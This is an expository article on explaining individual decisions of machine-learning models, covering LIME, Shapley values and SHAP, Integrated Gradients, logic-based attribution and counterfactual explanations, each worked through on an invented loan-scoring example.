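# Explaining individual decisions of complex machine-learning models

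## What does it mean to explain one decision of a learned model?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable to people. Much of it concerns single cases, such as why a model gave an applicant a low credit score or marked a scan as suspicious. Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use complex models for decisions with serious consequences, and the models that do best on hard tasks often work in ways nobody can follow.

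Researchers have never agreed on what counts as an explanation. Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word, and concluded that it covers several different ideas. Distinguishing these ideas requires some background on what a model is and how people use one.

### From data to a decision

A model is a function, learned from data, that turns an input into an output. The input consists of features, which are single items of information such as income or the number of late payments. The output may be a score, a label or a piece of text. One of the simplest kinds is the linear model, which Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, write as

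y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ

Here y is the output, the x's are the feature values, a₀ is a baseline, and each k is a weight that determines how much its feature raises or lowers the output. The baseline and the weights are the model's parameters.

Training sets the parameters. Developers collect past cases with known results, such as borrowers who did or did not repay. A training program typically starts from arbitrary parameter values. It then runs the cases through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the known results, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating these steps many thousands of times. Nobody writes a rule about late payments. As *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) describes it, people formulate the task and gather the data, and the optimization finds the rule.

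Turning a model's output into a decision takes another step. A lender may approve every score above a cutoff, or a person may read the output and then choose. It isn't always obvious who makes the decision. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, point out that the employee who talks to a loan applicant usually just passes on the result of a rule that senior staff chose, so the senior staff are the ones deciding. For a medical model, they couldn't agree whether the doctor or the patient makes the decision. Whoever decides, an explanation of the output covers only part of the decision. It can explain why an applicant scored 40, but not why the lender set the cutoff at 60.

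In an invented example, a lender's model scores loan applications using three yes-or-no features: low income, high debt and a missed payment. The lender approves any application that scores at least 60. A reference applicant with none of the three problems scores 80. The applicant who wants an explanation has all three and scores 40, so the lender refuses the loan.

| Low income | High debt | Missed payment | Score | Decision |
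| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | no | 80 | approve |
| yes | no | no | 70 | approve |
| no | yes | no | 72 | approve |
| no | no | yes | 65 | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 50 | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | 55 | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | 57 | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | 40 | refuse |

A linear model would subtract a fixed number of points for each problem. Judging by the applicants with a single problem, it would subtract 10 for low income, 8 for high debt and 15 for a missed payment, so an applicant with all three would score 80 − 10 − 8 − 15 = 47. This model returns 40 because the problems interact. Low income lowers the score by 10 points when nothing else is wrong, by 22 when the applicant also has high debt (from 72 to 50), and by 17 when she has both of the other problems (from 57 to 40). So there is no single answer to how many points she lost because of her low income,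 even though the whole model is known.

### Why a visible model can still be opaque

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity. Companies and governments keep some models secret, to protect an investment or to stop people from gaming them. Most people can't read code or statistics, so they would learn nothing from a published model. And some models are so complex that nobody, including the engineers who built them, can connect the arithmetic to reasons a person could follow. Disclosure deals with secrecy, and an expert can help someone who lacks the technical training, but neither does much about complexity.

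A table for three yes-or-no features has eight rows, and one for thirty has more than a billion. In practice, developers don't store models as tables. A neural network, for instance, passes the input through many layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, often with millions of parameters. Lipton's strictest test of transparency is whether a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. With a million parameters, at one multiplication per parameter and one multiplication per second, a single output would take about 35 eight-hour days. The person would get the same score as the computer, but would probably have no better idea of what about the applicant mattered.

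Mumuni and Mumuni take the usual view that rule sets, decision trees and linear models are the most interpretable families. But Lipton argues that size can matter more than family, since an enormous linear model or a very deep tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even readable weights can mislead. For example, in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age or infancy.

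Even an accurate model can need explaining. Developers can establish a model's reliability by testing it on held-out cases with known results. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) notes that this works however opaque the model is, provided the test set is large enough and future cases resemble it. That condition can fail in ways that accuracy figures don't reveal. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This was correct on the hospital records because doctors had treated asthma patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care most urgently, those patients would have lost the treatment that was keeping them alive. Someone had to look at how the model handled asthma to see the problem.

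### Local and global, post-hoc and interpretable

A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all cases, while a local explanation accounts for one output. In the loan model example, the lender's decisions have a very short global explanation: applicants with at most one of the three problems get the loan, and everyone else is refused. The refused applicant learns little from this rule about what lowered her score from 80 to 40.

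A large model may have no global summary that is both short and true, which is much of the appeal of local methods. Carrillo and colleagues observe that a model too complex to describe as a whole may still follow a few simple rules near one case. Those rules may not hold for other cases, however.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output, so it needs no separate explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a method applied after training to a model that wasn't built to be readable. Many such methods use only inputs and outputs: they alter features, record the new scores, and infer from the differences which features mattered. Mumuni and Mumuni warn that the resulting explanation may not match how the model actually reached its output. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes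 what the model does, and an explanation can be very convincing without being very faithful.

Lipton points out that people's accounts of their own decisions are post-hoc too, which critics of post-hoc methods tend to skip. Nobody can trace those accounts back to the workings of the brain, yet other people find them useful.

### What the question "why" asks for

When the refused applicant asks why, she could be asking any of several questions. The most literal question is which features, in which combination, caused the model to output 40. Attribution methods try to answer it by giving each feature a number for its contribution.

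She may instead want a justification. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social-science research on explanation, uses the word for an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. The cause of a decision may not justify it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the example of an explanation that attributes 40% of a credit rejection to the applicant's age of 55. That explanation could describe the model accurately and still leave open whether a lender may hold someone's age against them.

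Public administration has a long tradition of justifying individual decisions. *What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) discusses a Danish law under which municipalities compensate parents for earnings they lose while caring for a child with a serious, chronic or long-term illness. A parent whose claim is rejected needs to know how the wording of the statute applies to the child's illness, and a list of model weights wouldn't explain that. Olsen and colleagues would hold software to the standard that already applies to human caseworkers, and they don't think officials should have to supply the weights.

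Huang and Grote use "justification" differently, to mean whether it is defensible to use the model on anyone at all. This includes whether the model is reliable and whether the quantity it predicts is a fair stand-in for what the institution cares about. They hold that experts have to establish this and that the public is entitled to an assurance that they have done so. A lender could meet this standard by publishing thorough documentation once, and a refused applicant would learn nothing from it about her own case. Olsen and colleagues, by contrast, hold that each refusal by a public body needs its own grounds.

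Or the applicant may want to know what to do next. She could seek recourse, which means accepting the present decision as correct and taking steps toward a better one next time. She could also contest the decision, which means arguing that it was wrong and that the lender should reverse it. Huang and Grote describe recourse as aimed at a future decision and contesting as aimed at a past one, and the two require different information. If the applicant really did miss a payment, she needs to know what would raise her score. If the bank has entered somebody else's missed payment on her file, advice about paying on time won't help her. She needs to know that a missed payment affected her score. An explanation can therefore be useful for one purpose but not the other. In another version of Górski's example, a 55-year-old applicant learns that the lender would have approved someone aged 50 or younger.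 She can't change her age, but the explanation gives her considerable grounds to contest the decision.

### Who is asking

*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes people's needs through the questions they ask. At least two of its question types closely fit the refused applicant: why she didn't get the result she hoped for, and what would have to change for her to get it.

A clinician or loan officer has to judge how far to rely on a model's output. Their needs change over time. A doctor new to a risk-assessment system wants an overview of it, and later, when seeing a patient, wants the reasoning for that patient. *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021) found that people who work closer to the model need more accurate explanations. Developers can handle the detail. Clinicians' needs are harder to meet because they need accuracy to check the system and plain language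 to convey the decision to a patient, and they often lack basic knowledge of AI.

Developers mostly want explanations that help them fix a model. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists debugging, choosing features and improving the training data among their uses for explanations. Auditors and regulators check whether models comply with rules on matters such as fairness, safety and privacy, according to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024). *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a similar role within banks, that of model risk analysts, who challenge a model before they approve it for use. A single local explanation is of limited value for this kind of work, because a pattern of unfair refusals shows up only across many cases.

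These interests can conflict. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry about applicants gaming a model they understand too well. The worry is realistic because, as Lipton points out, borrowers can improve their debt ratio, and therefore their score, by asking for a higher credit limit and keeping their spending the same, without becoming any more able to repay.

### From rule traces to post-hoc methods

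Programs with built-in explanations date from the 1970s. The best known is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics. MYCIN was an expert system, so it used rules from human specialists rather than parameters set by training. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, first published in 1977, shows how its explanations worked. In one consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in the hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN then prints the rule it is trying to apply. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). Under this rule, if the patient also did not catch the infection in the hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) that the organism belongs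 to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria.

A second WHY brings up the larger goal of identifying the organism. The command HOW works in the other direction and lists the basis for a fact already on record. The program cites a rule for the oxygen requirement, while for the gram stain it prints "You said so" with the number of the question the physician had answered.

There was little doubt that these answers were faithful, since the program printed the rules it was running. But they were incomplete, because they showed a physician which rules led to each conclusion without justifying the rules themselves. Clancey tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules and was surprised by how little the explanations helped them (*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, 1983). One rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight, but the program didn't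 contain the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bone and can blacken the permanent teeth. The order of MYCIN's questions also lacked a complete medical explanation, since it depended partly on the order in which people had entered the rules.

In consumer credit, the pressure to explain decisions came from a 1976 amendment to the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which gave refused applicants a right to specific reasons. The industry calls these adverse-action reasons. The amendment presumably encouraged lenders to keep using models from which they could read reasons directly. Lipton reports that FICO, the large American credit-scoring company, cited interpretability as a motivation for training its credit models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum like the one above into a probability.

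Neural networks and large collections of decision trees offer neither readable rules nor a short list of weights, and from 2016 researchers developed many post-hoc methods for explaining them. LIME, from 2016, fits a simple model to the complex model's behavior around a single case. SHAP, from 2017, divides an output among the features. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change in the input that would have changed the output, also became prominent in 2017. The survey by Carrillo and colleagues includes a 2008 method that already split single predictions into the effects of features, but 19 of its 26 methods date from 2016 or later. Unlike MYCIN's explanations, which consisted of the rules that had produced the answer, LIME's simple model only approximates the original and can disagree with it.

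## How much did each feature count toward the output?

The refused applicant scored 40 and the reference applicant scored 80, so an attribution method has to divide the 40-point difference among low income, high debt and a missed payment. The two obvious methods give totals other than 40. Adding each problem alone to the reference application lowers the score by 10, 8 and 15 points respectively, a total of 33. Fixing each problem alone on the refused application raises the score by 17, 15 and 10 points, a total of 42. The ranking also changes, since the missed payment has the largest effect under the first method and the smallest under the second.

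The trouble comes from the interactions, which are easier to see in a formula. Let i, d and m equal 1 if an applicant has low income, high debt or a missed payment, and 0 otherwise. This formula reproduces all eight scores in the loan table:

score = 80 − 10i − 8d − 15m − 12id + 5idm

Low income and high debt together lower the score by 12 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and an applicant with all three problems gets 5 points back. Attribution methods differ mainly in how they divide these 12-point and 5-point adjustments among the features.

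### LIME: a simple model fitted near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, the method that fits a simple model around a single case. It first describes the input as a set of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of an email or patches of similar pixels in an image. It makes altered copies by removing random parts, runs the model on each copy and records the outputs. Then it fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The weights of the linear model are the attributions. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

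Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²)

Here f is the complex model and the sum runs over the altered copies z. D is a copy's distance from the original, and the kernel width σ sets how fast a copy's weight falls with distance. The term Ω keeps g simple, in practice by limiting the number of features it uses.

The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so there is no need to sample. If all eight count equally, the best linear fit is

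score ≈ 81.75 − 14.75i − 12.75d − 13.75m

The four applicants with low income average 53.75 and the other four average 68.5, and the weight on income is the difference between these averages. The fit predicts 40.5 for the refused applicant, whose true value is 40.

Equal weights, however, ignore closeness, which the method was meant to take into account. Suppose D² is the number of problems removed and σ is 1.2, so that each removal roughly halves a copy's weight. The attributions become −15.8 for income, −13.8 for debt and −12.8 for the missed payment, which moves debt into second place. As σ shrinks further, they approach −17, −15 and −10, the effects of fixing one problem at a time. The order in which a lender lists its reasons can therefore depend on σ, and neither the model nor the applicant's file determines the right value.

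LIME's default kernel width for tabular data is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) argue in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* that this is too wide to be truly local. But when LIME has to sample, a narrow kernel leaves few copies with much weight, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations, as Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) explain in *ABLE*. Researchers noticed early that the explanations were uncertain in ways users couldn't see, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) was devoted to this problem.

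LIME can still be very useful for finding gross errors, because finding them doesn't require exact weights. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The words LIME picked out included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the message headers.

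LIME needs features that can describe what the model is responding to. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of image patches can't explain why, because the tone covers the whole image. And if the model is highly nonlinear close to the case being explained, no linear approximation will be faithful, however well LIME samples.

### Better samples and curved fits

Newer variants address both LIME's sampling and its linear fit. LEMON draws its samples directly from the neighborhood, whereas LIME samples widely and then gives distant copies little weight. HF-LIME, the method of Shrestha and colleagues, samples as LEMON does and replaces the linear fit with a piecewise linear one that can bend and include interactions.

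Shrestha and colleagues compared LIME, LEMON and HF-LIME on five datasets, with three types of model and six kernel widths. They measured how far the simple model's predictions fell from the complex model's on 50,000 new points around each case. On average, the error was 47% lower with LEMON than with LIME, and 65% lower with HF-LIME than with LIME. LEMON still fits a straight line, so a large part of the gain comes from sampling alone. How much HF-LIME's curve adds depends on the model. For a neural network trained on diabetes data, at LIME's default width, the error in the predicted probability was 0.242 with LIME, 0.145 with LEMON and only slightly lower, 0.139, with HF-LIME. For a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) trained on wine data, the corresponding errors were 0.376, 0.124 and 0.065.

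When a case is far from the model's decision boundary, nearly all its neighbors get the same label, so a local fit reveals little about what separates approval from refusal. ABLE, from Khadka and colleagues, addresses this by moving each neighbor just far enough to flip its label, then moving the result back just far enough to restore it. The two resulting points lie on either side of the boundary, and ABLE fits its linear model to many such pairs. On 18 neural networks trained on six datasets, it had the highest fidelity in 16 cases and the highest stability in 12. The fidelity result is strong, even though testing four variants of ABLE gave it more chances to come first.

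Both studies measure how well a simple model imitates a complex one. Even with a better imitation, a lender wouldn't know which neighborhood of inputs the applicant is asking about.

### Shapley values: averaging over every order

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. When this method is applied to a model, the players are the features. The value of a set of features S, written v(S), is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference input's values. Features join the set one at a time, and each is credited with the change in output when it joins. Because that change depends on which features joined earlier, the Shapley value averages it over every possible order.

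For low income, the calculation in full is:

| Order of joining | Score before low income joins | Score after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| income, debt, missed payment | 80 | 70 | −10 |
| income, missed payment, debt | 80 | 70 | −10 |
| debt, income, missed payment | 72 | 50 | −22 |
| missed payment, income, debt | 65 | 55 | −10 |
| debt, missed payment, income | 57 | 40 | −17 |
| missed payment, debt, income | 57 | 40 | −17 |

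The changes add up to −86, and dividing by six gives −14.3 for income. The same procedure gives −13.3 for the missed payment and −12.3 for debt, and the three values sum to exactly −40 before rounding. The Shapley value splits each interaction in the formula above evenly among the features involved. Income gets its own −10, half of the −12 it shares with debt, and a third of the 5 points that all three share.

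The general formula groups together the orders that have the same features in front:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of features that leave out feature i, and n is the number of features. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The even split follows from four requirements, and only the Shapley value meets them all. The attributions must add up to the whole difference between the output and its starting value (efficiency). Two features that make the same difference to every set must get the same attribution (symmetry), and a feature that never makes any difference must get zero (dummy). If a model is the sum of two others, its attributions must be the sums of theirs (additivity).

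Additivity is the disputed axiom. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that game theorists have long regarded it as more of a mathematical convenience than the others. It suits models that add their features' effects together. But if a model multiplies its features, and those features are independent and average zero, every feature gets the same Shapley value relative to the average output, even if one of them is a hundred times larger than the rest.

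The values are also easy to misread as advice. The applicant would gain 10 points by clearing the missed payment, not 13.3, even though its value is −13.3. That value is an average that includes applications quite unlike hers.

### SHAP and the cost of exact values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, now the most widely used software for this kind of attribution. The paper showed that LIME and five other methods all explain an output as a starting value plus one number per feature. Among explanations of this form, only Shapley values satisfy three properties. Local accuracy means that the starting value and the feature numbers add up to the model's output. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets zero. Consistency means that a feature's attribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes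 at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. The equal-weight linear fit above violates local accuracy because it returns 40.5 instead of the model's output.

Lundberg and Lee also found the weights that make LIME's regression produce Shapley values, a method they call Kernel SHAP. With three features, the fit must exactly match the reference applicant's score of 80 and the refused applicant's score of 40, and the other six scores count equally. The fit gives the Shapley values −14.3, −12.3 and −13.3. LIME's usual weights decrease with distance from the case, while Kernel SHAP's are symmetric and give the most influence to copies in which nearly all or nearly none of the features are present.

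"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" tested whether people divide credit the way Shapley values do by giving participants small puzzles. In one, a patient's sickness score was 5 with either fever or cough alone, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For the patient with both, each symptom's Shapley value is 1, the average of its effect when added first (+5) and when added second (−3). People's answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with LIME or with DeepLIFT, an earlier method for neural networks. This is modest evidence about what people find natural, because the comparison used the most common answer among 30 people for this puzzle and 52 for another.

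Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical because every added feature doubles the number of sets. The simplest remedy is to add the features in random orders and average each feature's changes across those orders. A single order (say income, debt, missed payment) gives changes of −10, −20 and −10. These already sum to −40, but the average for each feature settles only after many orders. In Lundberg and Lee's tests, Kernel SHAP reached similar accuracy with fewer runs of the model.

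*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes TreeSHAP, an algorithm that computes exact Shapley values for decision trees without listing every set of features. It moves down each tree, tracking what proportion of all the sets would end up in each leaf. The running time grows with T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the depth. A hundred trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6 take about 230,000 basic steps, however many features the dataset has.

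### Gradients for images and text

An image can have a million pixel values, too many for the methods above unless someone first groups them into patches. But a neural network's output usually changes smoothly with its input, so a program can calculate the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input value changes slightly. One backward pass through the network yields the gradient for every pixel. A saliency map shows the size of these gradients as brightness. For text, the network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the program combines the gradients for those numbers into one figure per word.

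A gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. If the loan formula also applied to values between 0 and 1, the gradient at the refused applicant would be −17 for income, −15 for debt and −10 for the missed payment, which sum to −42 rather than −40. The gradient can also miss a feature entirely. If a model subtracts 15 points for the first missed payment and nothing for later ones, a slightly higher or lower number makes no difference for an applicant with three missed payments. The gradient for that feature is therefore zero, although missed payments lowered his score by 15 points.

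Integrated Gradients, which Carrillo and colleagues date to 2017, deals with this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a reference input r to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + t(x − r))/∂xᵢ dt

As t goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from the reference to the real case. For the man with three missed payments, the line starts at zero missed payments and passes through the range where the first one affects the output, so the method counts the full −15.

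The attributions always sum to f(x) − f(r), a property called completeness. At each point on the line, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of the features' gradients, each multiplied by how fast that feature is changing. Adding up those rates over the whole line gives the total change in output, and each attribution is one feature's part of that total. In the loan example, i, d and m all equal t along the line, so the gradient for income is −10 − 12t + 5t². Its integral from 0 to 1 is −10 − 6 + 5/3, or about −14.3.

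This equals the Shapley value, and the values for debt and the missed payment match too. The match depends on the loan formula containing only products of different features. In general the methods can disagree, because Integrated Gradients follows one diagonal path while the Shapley value averages over paths that switch one feature at a time. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a few dozen or a few hundred points. Completeness provides a check on the approximation, since the program needs more points if the attributions don't add up to the difference in output.

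### Compared with what?

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both explain a difference from a reference input that someone has to choose. So far the reference has been an applicant with no problems. But the refused applicant might reasonably compare herself with someone who barely got the loan, such as the applicant with one missed payment who scored 65. She scored 25 points lower. Income gets −13.5, debt gets −11.5, and the missed payment gets zero because both applicants have one. A lender that would rather not discuss a feature could drop it from the explanation by choosing a reference with the same value.

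SHAP normally uses an average over many cases instead of a single reference. If all eight kinds of applicant were equally common, the average score would be 61.1 and the gap 21.1. The attributions would be −8.0 for income, −7.0 for debt and −6.0 for the missed payment, which now has the smallest effect.

| Calculation | Low income | High debt | Missed payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each problem alone | −10 | −8 | −15 |
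| Gradient at the applicant | −17 | −15 | −10 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | −14.75 | −12.75 | −13.75 |
| Linear fit, closer copies count more | −15.8 | −13.8 | −12.8 |
| Shapley, against the applicant with no problems | −14.3 | −12.3 | −13.3 |
| Shapley, against the average score | −8.0 | −7.0 | −6.0 |

None of these rows contains an arithmetic mistake. They answer different questions about the same model and the same person.

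The average output is an odd baseline because, as Kumar and colleagues note, it may not correspond to any possible case. No applicant in the table scores the average of 61.1. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem for medicine in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*. They describe a patient with a predicted risk of 15%, compared with an average of 10%. The SHAP values are +2 points for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for medication. The researchers caution that the "average" patient may not resemble anyone a doctor typically sees.

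For images, the reference is often entirely black. Integrated Gradients multiplies by xᵢ − rᵢ, so a black pixel gets zero even when the network recognized the black area. Completeness holds for any reference, so checking it doesn't help identify a bad one.

### What it means to remove a feature

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the program has to fill in values. When features are correlated, it can do this in two ways. The interventional version draws values for the missing features without regard to the features it has kept. The conditional version draws only values that plausibly occur with the kept features.

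Suppose the lender's files also record a postcode group that coincides exactly with low income, which the model does not use, and that the eight kinds of applicant are again equally common. The interventional version gives the postcode zero and leaves the other values at −8.0, −7.0 and −6.0. In the conditional version, learning the postcode reveals the income, which changes the expected score, so the postcode gets credit. Income and postcode get −3.9 each, debt −7.4 and the missed payment −5.9, so debt is now the largest factor because of a column the model does not use.

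Some researchers regard this as a flaw, while others think it is what an auditor needs. If the model did use the postcode as a stand-in for a legally protected feature, the conditional version could show the protected feature's indirect influence. But Kumar and colleagues point out that the results then depend on which columns the auditor includes. Two fairness audits of effectively the same model could report different numbers because one included a duplicate feature. One proposed remedy is to count only orders that add causes before their effects, which requires knowing which features cause which.

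The interventional version avoids this by running the model on combinations of feature values that can't occur. If a lender's model uses income, debt and the ratio of debt to income, changing the income alone produces an applicant whose ratio doesn't match their income and debt. The training data contained no such applicants, so the model's output for them may be meaningless, but it still goes into the average.

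Users may not know which version they have. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version, but Kernel SHAP assumes that features are independent, so according to Kumar and colleagues it estimates the interventional version. The interventional version seems the better choice for explaining what the model did with an applicant's data, provided the features can vary separately. The conditional version is better suited to finding out what the model's output reveals about the applicant.

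### Can an irrelevant feature get credit?

The harshest criticism of SHAP applies even when no features are correlated. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) showed that exact Shapley values can give credit to a feature that is irrelevant to an output and none to a feature that matters. A feature is irrelevant here if it belongs to no minimal set of feature values that is enough to fix the output.

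*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the smallest example, a model with two yes-or-no features. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on the second. When both are 1, the first feature alone determines the output, but its Shapley value, measured against the average over all four inputs, is 0, while the second feature's is 0.25. Knowing the first feature raises the expected output by 0.25 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.25 if it is added second, so the two effects average to 0.

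Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked how common such problems are in all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 99.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature got a nonzero value for at least one input. In 61.7%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for some input, and in 1.9%, an irrelevant feature ranked above every other for some input. These percentages count a function even if only one of its 16 inputs has the problem, so they overstate how often any one explanation is affected. An irrelevant feature ranked first in 1,664 of about 1.05 million combinations of function and input, or less than 0.2%. Nobody knows how these rates carry over to trained models with many features.

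A defender of SHAP can reply that Shapley values were never guaranteed to do what the critics want. The dummy requirement guarantees zero only to a feature that makes no difference to any set, and the second feature in the example does make a difference when the first is 0. The loan model shows why someone might want to give such a feature credit. Another applicant has low income and high debt but no missed payment. She scores 50 and the lender refuses her. It would also have refused her with a missed payment, so her clean record is irrelevant to the refusal. If the output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, SHAP gives −1/3 each to income and debt and +1/6 to the clean record. That seems fair, because a clean record counts in an applicant's favor even though it wasn't enough here.

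This defense works less well against the other half of the charge, because an explanation that gives zero to the one feature that determined the output will mislead almost anyone who reads it. Using a single reference input doesn't fix the example either. If the reference sets both features to 0, the first feature gets 0.5 and the second gets 1, so the irrelevant feature still gets the higher score. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) also consider such reference inputs inadequate in *The Explanation Game*.

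The critics now attribute the problem to the choice of v(S), the value of a set, and have proposed a new definition that keeps Shapley's averaging. Under this definition, a set is worth 1 if fixing its features guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, the first feature then gets all the credit. For the second loan applicant, income and debt each get half the credit for the refusal, and her clean record gets none. For the original applicant, any two of the three problems guarantee a refusal, so each gets a third. An irrelevant feature can never get credit, but the attributions no longer show that low income lowered the original applicant's score more than high debt did.

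Checking a guarantee is also harder than computing an average, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible input. In a July 2026 talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva listed logic-based explanation as workable by 2022 for random forests but hard in practice for neural networks. Checking a sample of inputs instead gives a guarantee that covers only the sample. A lender with a tree-based credit model could reasonably compute both kinds of attribution, using SHAP for the points and the logic-based version to make sure that every reason it gives had some bearing on the refusal.

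## What would have changed the output, and what was enough to fix it?

Attributions divide up the 40 points that the refused applicant lost, but they aren't designed to show what would get her to 60. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for this in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant can use this explanation without knowing how the model works, and the lender doesn't have to disclose the model.

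### Searching for the nearest input with a different output

A counterfactual search is training in reverse: it keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input until the output reaches a target. Wachter and colleagues look for the input x′ that minimizes

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual input, f is the model, y′ is the target output and d is the distance between the actual input and the new one. The first term grows as the output misses the target, and the second grows as the new input moves away from the actual one. The program solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to y′. It also starts from several random inputs, because a single search can get stuck on a poor answer.

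A bad choice of the distance function d can produce absurd answers. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance-exam score and their race. They asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, ordinary squared distance gave a grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. Exam scores vary over a much wider range than grade averages, so an impossible jump in grades counted as a small change. After the researchers scaled each feature by its standard deviation, the answer became 2.9 and 34.1.

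The distance they recommend is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, the typical gap between feature k and its median in the data. Squared distances make one large change cost more than several small ones, which spreads the changes over many features. Absolute differences don't, so they tend to give sparse answers, meaning answers that change only a few features.

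This is only a tendency. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) tested the method on small neural networks for 21 datasets with an average of 27 features. The counterfactuals it found changed 20 features on average, when changing about two would have been enough. The figure of 20 includes tiny changes, so it probably makes the counterfactuals look worse than they are. But in 11% of cases the method found no valid counterfactual.

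The recommended distance also fails for yes-or-no features. If most applicants have never missed a payment, for example, the median deviation for that feature is zero, and the formula divides by zero. The simplest alternative is to count how many features change.

The same kind of search can produce adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model go wrong. In image recognition, a change that people can barely see may give a picture a different label. Tiny adjustments to thousands of pixels suit an attacker, who wants nobody to notice the change, but people could learn little from an explanation that listed them. An explanation should also be plausible, meaning that the new input could really occur. Wachter and colleagues suspected that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and thought researchers would have to describe that space better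 before relying on counterfactuals for images. For tabular data, a program can restrict the search to inputs that resemble real cases.

### Three equally short answers

Fixing a single problem would leave the refused applicant below 60, at 57, 55 or 50. Fixing any two is enough:

| Problems fixed | Problem left | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| low income, high debt | missed payment | 65 |
| high debt, missed payment | low income | 70 |
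| low income, missed payment | high debt | 72 |

If distance is the number of changed features, all three answers are equally close and the search can't rank them, so whoever picks one decides what the applicant is told. If the lender mentions only income and debt, she'll have no reason to check whether the missed payment on her file is the bank's mistake.

Outputs of trained models often have more than three closest counterfactuals. Ignatiev and colleagues tried to list every closest counterfactual, by number of features changed, for 3,755 outputs of tree-based models. The search finished within five minutes in 3,327 cases. In those cases, the median number of closest counterfactuals was 19 and the largest was 17,697. Some of them change the same features and differ only in the new values, so these counts overstate the number of distinct pieces of advice. The 428 unfinished searches probably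 include cases with even more counterfactuals.

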